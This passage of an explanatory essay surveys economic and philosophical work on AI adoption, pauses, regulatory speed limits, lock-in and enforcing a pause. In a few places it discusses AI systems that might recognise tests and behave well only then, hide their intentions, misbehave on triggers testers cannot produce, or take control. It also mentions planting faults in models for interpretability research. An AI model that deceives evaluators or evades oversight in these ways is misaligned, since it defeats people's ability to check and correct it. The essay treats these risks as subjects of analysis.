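Their numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to count lesser harms. A disaster would arrive after twenty years on average, do damage worth between one and five times a sector's output, and leave half of the sectors that had switched unable to return to the old technology. The discount rate is 4 per cent and the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. By then the planner's probability of disaster has fallen to about 3 per cent in the first case and about 1 per cent in the second.

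These figures are for a technology that adds a point or two to economic growth, so they are of little use to someone who expects AI to replace remote workers within five years. Growth might then exceed the discount rate, where the model gives no answer. Learning at this rate would also be far too slow to help, since five quiet years would only lower the planner's estimate from 20 to about 16 per cent.

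In the model, a firm left alone switches to the new technology earlier than the planner would, because it counts only the part of the damage that falls on itself. The paper proposes taxes set separately for each sector, or what it calls a regulatory sandbox, which bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a certain date while the other sectors choose freely.

This assumes that knowledge arrives at the same speed whatever people do. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made this assumption "mostly for simplicity", and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. Taken literally, though, the assumption means that the planner would learn just as much if no sector used AI.

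### Learning by doing

The economist Joshua Gans objects to that assumption, which he calls "lab learning." Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares it with a world in which harms appear only when people use the technology. In his two-period model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals first-period adoption as a share of full adoption, so it ranges from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

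Gans then asks how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, relative to what a planner who will learn nothing would adopt. Here, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI based on its average payoff alone, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | AI can be withdrawn | AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Faster | Slower for optimists, can be faster for pessimists |
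| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

An invented example shows what drives the difference. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but has a 26 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 per period. The planner values the second period at 90 per cent of the first. AI's expected net loss is 0.04 per period, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt it.

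If the planner can withdraw AI after the first period, full adoption is worth −0.04 + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.63. The planner accepts a small expected loss to learn whether AI is safe, and keeps it only if it is. If the planner delayed instead, they would face the same choice a period later with no more evidence.

If AI can't be withdrawn, full adoption loses about 0.08 over the two periods. The best choice is a partial trial at 47 per cent of full scale, which is worth 0.12. If the trial shows no harm, the planner's probability that AI is harmful drops to about 16 per cent, which is low enough to justify expanding. But a laboratory test with the same 47 per cent chance of detecting harm would be worth 0.29, because it exposes nobody while it runs, so a planner who had one would wait for the result. Beliefs and irreversibility are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the evidence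 comes from use.

An optimist who puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent would adopt fully if nothing could be learned. With learning by doing and no way back, the same person should start at about 69 per cent of full scale. Learning therefore draws optimists and pessimists towards the middle. It does so only up to a point, since a planner who puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent should stay out altogether. (The formula in the January 2024 draft would still allow a small trial at 30 per cent, but it omits the comparison with never adopting.)

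Gans was responding partly to the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the rate of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, six months without a disaster would lower a 20 per cent probability of disaster to 19.6 per cent. But the letter also asked laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, so the pause should be judged by how much that work could have achieved.

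Laboratory testing reveals some harms better than others. Gans thinks testing before release works well for drugs or building materials, because test results are a good guide to what happens outside the laboratory. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A new social media algorithm, for example, might seem harmless at first but change how people behave once it is widely used. Regulators could learn very little about harms of that kind, even from a long period of testing.

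A second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024), considers two competing designs for the same technology. Using one teaches nothing about the other, so if every sector adopts the first, society finds out whether it is harmful but knows no more about the alternative it might need. The paper gives nuclear power as an example of how one design can gain a lead. American companies developed light-water reactors for civilian use because the navy had chosen them for submarines, and other designs fell behind, including heavy-water reactors that were probably safer.

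Gans concludes that making companies liable for harm after it occurs is often better than restricting a technology in advance, because a company that may have to pay later will take the risk into account from the start. He also finds that a society may do better to put more research into the leading design than to spread it across several, since a good enough design can be worth keeping even if it does some harm. His main model assumes that the harm stays the same size as the technology improves. This second conclusion would be a dangerous rule in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where the harm grows in proportion to the technology's improvement. A company also cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, which limits how well liability can work for AI.

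A limited test is a compromise between laboratory testing and general use. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that mandatory testing alone was not enough to reach the best outcome, but that cheap mandatory tests combined with liability came close. The 2026 version proposes a two-step policy. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a sandbox experiment, and after the experiment decides whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it. In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society. It depends on being able to test the algorithm without releasing it, which is easier for a model on a company's own servers than for one with open weights.

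### A company that knows more than its regulator

In the models so far, the planner and the companies see the same evidence. In practice, the company that builds a system usually learns about it first and has reasons to keep quiet. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who doesn't know what the company will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything at all. In their main model, learning happens only as development proceeds, and nobody can reverse development.

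They are especially worried about what they call weak optimism. Suppose a company gains 10 if its next system is safe and loses 20 if it is not, while society gains 10 or loses 90. The company will go ahead once it believes the system is more than 67 per cent likely to be safe, but society should insist on 90 per cent. If a series of tests without incident convinces everyone that the likelihood is 80 per cent, the company will continue when society would want it to stop. This is likely to happen when harms are rare and extreme, because confidence slowly grows while nothing bad happens for a long time. The paper shows that without a firm upper limit, the result for society can be arbitrarily bad.

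The proposed solution is a fixed fee for taking part in risky development and a hard quota on how far that development may go. Below the quota, the company pays nothing extra for going further, so the regulation does not distort how the company responds to bad news. If a company that bears only part of the harm decides to stop, society would want it to stop too. Its wish to continue is much weaker evidence that society would want it to continue, so the quota has to hold even when the company says the news is good. If the regulator also learns as development proceeds, it should adjust the quota as its own belief about safety changes.

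### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In the paper, a company can raise the level of a technology, meaning its scale or how widely people use it, but can never lower it. Raising the level produces information and risks permanent harm. Holding it steady may also produce information over time, but it postpones the benefits. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other, since a side effect may appear only after a technology has reached a certain level and stayed there for some years.

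They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The company may go more slowly at no charge. For example, a regulator might permit level 2 this year and expect to permit level 3 next year. If the tests at level 2 go badly, or a problem with level 1 comes to light, the cap stays at level 2. If the company privately learns of a danger before it reaches level 2, it can stop at level 1, and society keeps the option of not advancing even though the regulator did not know of the danger.

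The paper proves that the speed limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee of any rule when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants. The company may know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule could do better than the regulator's own plan. So no rule can guarantee more than that plan is worth. The speed limit always delivers at least this much, because a better-informed company can depart from the plan only by going more slowly, and whatever makes it cautious is an even stronger reason for society to be cautious.

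That last step depends on the assumption that the company captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes some of the harm, and so is more willing than society to take risks. This seems to describe a leading AI company. It doesn't describe a developer that would bear all the blame for an accident and receive little of the benefit, such as a small laboratory working on defences against pandemics. Such a developer might move too slowly, and a speed limit wouldn't speed it up.

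A regulator may later want to abandon a rule that looked good in advance. The rule may have promised payments that no longer serve a purpose, or the company may hold back or push ahead to influence the next version. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, at every later point, no replacement would do at least as well against every possible company and better against some. Other rules can match the speed limit's worst-case guarantee, for example by adding payments that vary with how far the company goes below the cap. But the regulator could later improve on those payments, so it would be tempted to rewrite them. The speed limit involves no payments, and its cap is what the regulator would choose anyway with its current information. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the full guarantee.

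This only partly helps a regulator who fears that a restriction will outlast the reasons for it, because the regulator in the model always acts in society's interest. A real agency might keep a cap because it benefits the agency's staff or the companies that have already reached the permitted level.

In this framework, a complete halt is a speed limit of zero. It is reasonable if time and research keep producing evidence during the halt, because the regulator can raise the limit when the evidence is good. If only further development produces evidence, the regulator will know no more in ten years than it knows now and will have no new reason to lift the halt, so a pause can become permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

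Another reason to slow down, which doesn't depend on learning, is that delay gives researchers time to make a dangerous technology safer and governments time to build institutions. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to cover this by letting a harmful technology become safe at a rate that is lower when the technology is more advanced. A speed limit is still the best rule in this version, but the right cap depends on how quickly the safety work succeeds. Someone who expects that work to succeed can support a pause without expecting to learn anything about how dangerous AI was to begin with.

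### Rivals, and harms that nobody survives

All of these models have a single regulator and no rival state, so the technology advances only as far as that regulator permits. If one government imposes a speed limit and another does not, the most advanced systems keep improving elsewhere. The cautious country may learn something from its rival's experience without taking the first risks itself, but it can't cap harms that cross borders. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them. For AI, these are probably harder problems than working out the cap.

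The models also assume that someone can still act on what is learned. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner sees the disaster and moves as many sectors as possible back to the old technology. In Gans's model, the benefit of early adoption comes from withdrawing AI after one bad period. If the first clear sign of danger were extinction or the loss of human control, the knowledge would be useless. Learning by doing would then help only to the extent that it produced earlier warnings, such as an accident serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their fixed rate of exchange between economic output and damage may not hold for existential risk.

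### Which questions about AI can wait for an answer?

Evidence about how people and governments behave comes mainly from observing them over time. For example, several years of compliance or cheating would show whether the American and Chinese governments honour their planned protocol for keeping the most advanced models away from terrorists. No experiment on a model can establish this. This evidence bears on whether cooperation can work, and governments can collect it whether or not companies are training stronger systems.

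Research on existing models can answer questions about the methods developers use to check them. One current question is whether tools for reading a model's internal states can find a fault that doesn't show in the model's behaviour. To test this, researchers can plant a fault in an existing model and ask another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, to look for it. This work could continue during a pause on stronger systems if the terms let researchers keep access to existing models and enough computing power to study them. A pause that cut off both would prevent much of the learning meant to justify it.

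It is harder to find out whether the same tools will still work on a much more capable system before anyone has built it. Developers face this question now about systems that could carry out AI research with little human help. Results from weaker models offer some guidance, but a stronger model may differ in ways that matter, such as whether it can recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts.

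In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The absence of harm is the weaker reason because, as they had explained in earlier work, a record without significant harm can produce too much confidence when the possible harm is rare and extreme. The knowledge gained is a better reason, since researchers could not have learned from GPT-4 alone what its successors would do. But the letter proposed only a delay, so researchers could still have learned much of this more slowly.

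A government that imposes a pause therefore has to decide how much evidence from existing models would be enough to end it. If it insists on direct proof that stronger systems are safe, it is asking for evidence that could only come from the systems it has forbidden.

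## Could AI make a political arrangement permanent?

In the earlier worked example, k was the chance that a temporary restriction never ends. That chance might seem near zero for any political arrangement, since governments have always fallen, legislatures have repealed laws and monopolies have lost their markets. If so, a bad choice about AI governance might last for decades, but later generations would be able to choose again.

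Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman dispute this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would do so.

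### Why regimes have ended

Foreign powers ended many past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime just by existing. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were plainly better off.

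Regimes depend on people who can change sides, and a coup may succeed because the army joins it or stands aside. When a leader dies, the successor may want something different. New technology changes what people value and which ideas spread. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. Even loyal followers may not know what the founders would have wanted in a new situation. For instance, the Bible's writers wrote down too little for anyone to find out what they would have thought about a modern moral dilemma.

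Laws and monopolies end for similar reasons, when a new government has other priorities or a competitor finds a cheaper method.

It is unclear how much each cause matters. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, a ruler who can't die of old age soon loses power for some other reason, so a permanent regime would have to deal with nearly all the causes at once.

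### Storing a goal exactly

An institution meant to last needs a record of its goal detailed enough to settle cases its founders never imagined. With AGI, the founders could explain to an AI system how they would decide a wide range of hard cases, then keep that system as the authority on what they meant. If whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software) became possible, they could keep copies of themselves for the same purpose.

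The record also has to survive without errors. Computers store data as separate digits, so an institution can keep several copies, compare them and use the majority value for each digit. If each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of damage, a majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. The same method works for computation. To keep the error rate constant, the hardware for each step only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

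These figures assume that copies fail independently. A fire can destroy every copy in a building, so the institution has to spread them around the world. Distance does not protect against a flaw that all the copies share, such as a security hole in the software. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure about cybersecurity, and suggest that some hacks might do worldwide damage only where power is very centralised.

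Exact storage also preserves the founders' mistakes. If they misjudged something or explained it badly, the safeguards against drift would also prevent correction. An institution could allow change through a few routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The authors think this kind of stability might well be good, but a constitution that voters can freely amend makes very little permanent except voting.

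### Enforcing the goal without human staff

Rulers have had to fear their officials and soldiers because people have wishes of their own. AI systems could safely replace those officials and soldiers only if developers solved alignment, which nobody has done yet.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. The AI systems don't need to be more capable than humans. Aligning them can be slow and expensive, because an institution that is already dominant can forbid competing systems. Their goals also only need to be close to the intended ones. For example, a system enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction can judge some borderline cases differently from its designers, as long as it stops clear violations.

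Even a well-aligned system might change over time. It has to keep learning about the world, and new experience could shift its goals if they are mixed up with everything else it knows, as people's seem to be. One proposal is for the institution to regularly reset its systems to a version it has tested. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, give them the facts in different orders and check whether they agree. Systems that have learned little could supervise those that have learned a lot, using tools that read a model's internal states.

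Testing could miss a disloyal system that misbehaves only when it sees something it can recognise but testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution could closely supervise its systems whenever something so unusual appeared. If certain arguments kept destabilising its systems, it could also ban those arguments and, in the extreme case, halt philosophical and technological progress altogether.

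These premises are hard to combine. Alignment is easier for an institution that already dominates, but the institution needs many loyal AI systems to stay dominant. Its founders would therefore have to make alignment work well enough while they still had competitors, when slow and expensive methods would put them at a disadvantage.

If nobody solves alignment, the authors think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in control than ordinary politics is to continue. They think that outcome might be just as hard to reverse.

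### Surviving disasters and rivals

An institution that kept its software, AI systems and supplies in many places could lose everything only in a worldwide disaster. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a natural disaster causes extinction or permanent collapse this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do worldwide damage mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills plants. AI systems could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy while the sunlight was blocked.

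Human opponents are a harder problem, which the paper largely assumes away by considering an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an institution could have more loyal AI systems than there are people, and assign one to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched, which is more than most countries produce per head. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later the cost might be about $300 to $15,000 a year.

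Such close surveillance may be unnecessary, because the institution mainly has to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space.

The assumption of dominance is probably the weakest part of the argument, at least for the near future. A single project would have to win outright, or most of the world's powers would have to agree on what to make permanent. The paper treats reaching agreement as a larger obstacle than cost, but speculates that AI could help, because states that distrust each other could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise.

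The argument also does not apply equally to the three paths. It depends on AGI, or something close to it, which an enforced pause would probably forbid, so a permanent ban would need some other way to last.

### Other events with lasting effects

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill responds to the objection that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade. He looks for events that could easily have gone another way, and whose effects would last for much of civilisation's future and predictably make it better or worse. Constitutions and treaties that AGI enforces are one example, and the table gives several others.

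| Event | Why its effects might last |
|---|---|
| People stop ageing, or copy their minds into software | The same rulers can stay in power with the same values |
| People can choose the values of AI systems and of their own children | A regime can create a population that approves of it |
| People can edit their own beliefs | Believers can make themselves unable to doubt |
| Technology reaches its limits | No new invention upsets the existing order |
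| One group gains power over the whole world | No outside competitor forces it to change |
| Defence becomes far easier than attack, perhaps between star systems | Whoever holds territory at the start can keep it |

Lock-in usually means that most people want a change and can't get one. This definition excludes a population designed to approve of its rulers, so MacAskill prefers the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, under which a feature of the future becomes locked in when the range of ways it could turn out narrows sharply.

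He estimates that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement about technologies that mostly don't exist yet. His claim that people in power would try to entrench themselves has much better historical support. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

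### From decades to millennia

An institution could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to hold power for ten years. It uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

If the first period is a decade and each later period is twice as long as the one before, ten periods add up to more than 10,000 years. A government with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period has a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten. But if it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years is about 1 in 38,000. So even a government that is very stable at the beginning needs its yearly risk of collapse to keep halving.

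A good record can't show that the risk will keep falling. An institution that has lasted a century without failing could still, on that evidence alone, have a yearly failure rate of nearly 3 per cent. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly rate below about 1 in 1.4 million. Evidence for such a low rate would have to come from understanding how the institution works, and researchers understand data storage much better than AI systems' goals.

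Finnveden and colleagues similarly regard the premises about storing goals and preventing disruption as solid, and those about alignment and drift as less certain. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if no alien civilisation interfered.

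A government can choose a path for AI without settling whether AI could make a political arrangement permanent. A regime that could last fifty years would be irreversible for most of the people living under it, and that might take much weaker technology than permanence would.

### Lock-in that nobody chooses

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how lock-in could happen without any person or AI system planning it, with people permanently losing their influence.

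They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. About 60 per cent of US GDP pays for labour, and about 70 per cent is consumer spending. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. That reason weakens once AI does the work, because a state that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits has little incentive to listen to its citizens.

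Ordinary competition could cause this. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI make them faster. Workers stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes their replacement more likely. Companies use their growing profits to influence politics and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have protected people's economic position. People could be getting richer throughout, so they might not notice how much influence they had lost.

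In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, as in *AGI and Lock-in*, governments and companies would stop depending on human staff who could refuse to cooperate. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* requires somebody to end competition, but here competition drives the change. Cooperation between several developers would therefore not be enough to prevent it, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

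The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role, because people who kept a few jobs essential to the state would keep some leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, notes that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The historical evidence also comes from states that needed their citizens' labour and gave them more rights. No modern economy has yet stopped needing people, so it is reasonable to expect that states would reduce those rights if they no longer needed the labour, but this hasn't been observed.

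### When models and their users learn from each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how beliefs alone could become stuck. Developers train language models on what people write and prefer. People then consult the models, treat the answers as an independent opinion and become more confident. The next model learns from those more confident people, so everyone ends up counting the same evidence several times.

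In the paper's mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each round, everyone takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI combines the people's beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and the people give the AI's answer a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. The group becomes certain of a false answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

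Below this threshold, new measurements eventually correct early errors. Above it, recycled opinion grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so chance results in the first few rounds determine the outcome. With 100 people and one AI, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

People tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so the model does not necessarily imply that a chatbot with millions of users makes false beliefs inevitable. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users.

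Qiu and colleagues next used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an expert. The expert was the same model and only summarised the group's own views. Opinions on all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, converged near one extreme or the other. The simulated people received no new evidence about the topics, so the experiment shows the feedback loop with little to counteract it.

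For evidence from real use, the researchers analysed about 840,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through one website over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' own messages, mainly those about morality, politics or religion. On their main measure, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downward on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. This fits the hypothesis, since the newer versions had learned from more recent human data. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of variety fell after the switches, but only two falls were statistically significant.

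The paper describes these results as early-stage evidence and leaves the cause of the drops uncertain. Less varied messages also don't show that beliefs have become fixed, since people may have settled on a few things the chatbot did well. The results justify watching for the feedback loop but are weak evidence that it has locked anything in.

### Why permanence matters so much

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom defines existential catastrophe to include extinction, a permanent end to technological progress, and an advanced civilisation with a terrible flaw that nobody can fix. He gives these outcomes great weight because they would affect so many people. He estimates that at least ten million billion people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. For someone who values those lives equally, a permanent harm to all of them outweighs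 almost any temporary one.

Bostrom also doubts that anyone now knows what the best future would be, so he sees great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, people's ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it. He argues against standing still, comparing humanity to a rocket in mid-air that will run out of fuel and crash if it only hovers. He thinks people eventually need more technology, insight and coordination, though it may be disastrous to acquire some technologies before gaining more insight and coordination.

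Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) accepts that focusing only on such catastrophes would make sense if likely futures fell into two sharply different groups, but argues that many actions can shape the long-term future in other ways. If many futures in between are possible, locking in a mediocre arrangement would also be a great loss.

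Toby Ord discusses one proposal for keeping options open, a long reflection, in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then deliberate for as long as necessary before making any lasting choice about what to do with the universe.

The proposal may itself require something close to permanence. Someone would have to stop any group from seizing control or settling distant star systems before the deliberation ended. Finnveden and colleagues note that people might want very stable institutions for this purpose, ones that only the results of the deliberation could change. The people running these institutions would have a great deal of power over when the deliberation ended and what counted as its result.

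### Who inherits the option

The value of keeping an option open depends on how its eventual holders would use it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this point to dispute the argument that people who doubt whether humanity's future will be good should still prevent extinction, because later generations will know more and can still choose to end humanity. The essay replies that in the worst futures nobody is likely to have both the power and the wish to make that choice. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm in bad futures to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, that would make worse decisions than people can now.

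The objection also affects choices about AI. In the earlier made-up project, r was the chance of stopping the project in time if the news was bad. Suppose a government expects that, in 70 per cent of all futures, the people in charge will be able and willing to stop it. If the government simply sets r at 0.7, starting now is worth 50.4. Waiting is worth 43.2 when k is 0.2, so starting looks better.

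But r should cover only the bad futures, because those are the only ones in which anyone needs to stop. Capable, well-meaning people may be in charge in all the good futures, which have a probability of 60 per cent. In that case, only 10 of the 70 percentage points are left for the bad futures. Those have a probability of 40 per cent, so r is 0.25. Starting now is then worth 36, and waiting is better.

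Lukas Gloor, whom the essay also quotes, shares the objection but thinks option value still matters somewhat. Even after long reflection, careful and well-meaning descendants would have some risks left to reduce, and what they knew might change which risks seemed most important. A reader commented that the essay's argument concerns extinction, and that people might wrongly conclude from it that keeping options open is useless in general.

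For AI governance, a practical reply is that people can influence who will hold the option. Voters who can dismiss a government and soldiers who can refuse an order both guard against misuse of the option. A government that replaces its soldiers with obedient AI systems removes the second safeguard, even if voters still have the legal right to change course.

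## How hard would an enforced pause be to lift?

Some critics of a pause on AI expect that governments would never lift it, so the world would lose the benefits of advanced AI for decades or for good. Others expect it to collapse after a few years and leave a more dangerous race behind. Both are possible, and which is more likely depends largely on enforcement. A pause that no country can escape may be hard to end even when the reasons for it have gone, while one that any country can leave may end before anyone has learned enough to make AI safe.

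If a restriction collapses early, development resumes while people still don't know whether it is safe. In the earlier worked example, k does not cover this loss, because it is only the chance that a restriction never ends.

### How a temporary pause could become indefinite

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) estimates a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society will legally restrict advanced AI, with no fixed end date, for more than ten years after an unregulated market would have spread it. He defines advanced AI as systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. His estimate is personal and includes laws that governments mean to be permanent from the start, so it can't be used as a value for k. It also counts an eleven-year delay with no end date as indefinite, though many supporters of a pause would call such a delay a success.

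Barnett describes three ways a lasting pause could come about. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a pause that was meant to be short. Or they could set requirements so strict that nobody can meet them, which he compares to American nuclear power, where new plants are legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

As an example of a short measure that lasted, Barnett cites Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. But Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had weakened it only in 2010, so the moratorium brought back an older policy that many voters supported. The case is better evidence that a short halt helps people who already want a permanent one. Barnett expects such people to appear for AI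 too, such as workers who fear for their jobs.

The agency that enforces a pause might also prefer to keep it, because its staff would be blamed for a disaster after a relaxation but hardly at all for medicines that went uninvented because of the pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits this risk by giving the head of its technical body a four-year term, renewable once. An Executive Council appoints the head, can recall them, and controls the budget. But the technical body also tests the AI models that the treaty still allows, and uses the results to advise on whether the limits need revising. Governments would therefore get much of their evidence about the pause from the organisation that runs it.

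Vetoes are a more direct obstacle. The council's first members are the United States and China, and it can change the rules only by consensus, so the existing limits stay if they disagree. Suppose each member has an 80 per cent chance of supporting an end to the pause when the evidence is good, and they decide independently. The chance that all members support it is then 64 per cent with two members and only 33 per cent with five. The draft keeps the council small partly so that it can respond quickly, but it allows other powerful states to join later. A member could also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. A country that expected to lose the race after a restart might oppose one, or demand a trade concession in return for its vote.

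A pause could also last because nobody can pass the test for ending it. Barnett points out that the danger many researchers fear most is an AI system that hides its intentions even under close inspection. If the law requires strict proof that a system is not doing this, he doubts that companies could supply it in decades, let alone six months. A commenter on his essay replied that a pause need not work this way, since experts could approve particular kinds of AI as they became confident in them. That would help with a system for reading X-rays, but less with a general system that can plan and deceive, which is the kind the pause is mainly meant to address.

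Finally, people might get used to a pause. In any given year, another twelve months of delay looks minor next to even a small risk of catastrophe, so a government could extend the pause every year without ever choosing a permanent ban. Barnett imagines that over centuries people might come to see technological standstill as natural, though he doesn't find this particularly plausible.

### Cheaper computing needs more surveillance

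A limit on training gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. MIRI's draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It also bans keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so someone who stays within that limit can't easily break the training ban. But better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about 3 each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips would need only about eight weeks to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today. To keep the original four-year margin, the authorities would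 have to lower the limit to less than one chip.

The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, a step it describes as regrettable. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and proposes checking on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Even this might not be enough. The transformer architecture, on which current language models are built, was worth about two years of ordinary progress when it appeared, and another such advance could come with little warning. A kind of AI that needed far fewer chips could escape the limits altogether.

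Barnett's figures also support this. Training with 10²⁴ operations cost around $1 million in 2023, and one estimate of the brain's computing power implies that this much computing could eventually be enough to train human-level AI. The price of computing has halved every two to three years. At that rate, if a ban on chip production made chips eleven times as expensive, seven to ten years of hardware progress would bring the price back down. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. He also worries that a pause would leave distrust and corruption behind after it ended. He notes that East Germans were still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians decades after reunification.

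The hardware part of this argument assumes that chips keep improving even under a regime that restricts chip-making. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so governments that controlled those companies could slow the improvement considerably. They would then have less reason to expand surveillance, although the regime would have to be much stricter from the start.

Another reader of the essay objected that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. If so, the rising cost of surveillance makes an early collapse more likely and a permanent pause less likely. Barnett's own comparison with tax havens supports the objection. Governments have repeatedly failed to get rid of tax havens because each haven profits from staying one, and he expects the profits from AI to be far larger. His argument shows that a very long pause would be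 costly to maintain, but it gives much less reason to think that governments would maintain one.

### How a pause could collapse too early

MIRI's team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

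Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026) that a joint pause would require each government to give up an advantage now without being sure that its rivals had done the same. Inspectors can examine a nuclear enrichment plant, but AI depends on data, algorithms and skilled people scattered across the world. His evidence is that American controls on chip exports did not stop China, where the manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year.

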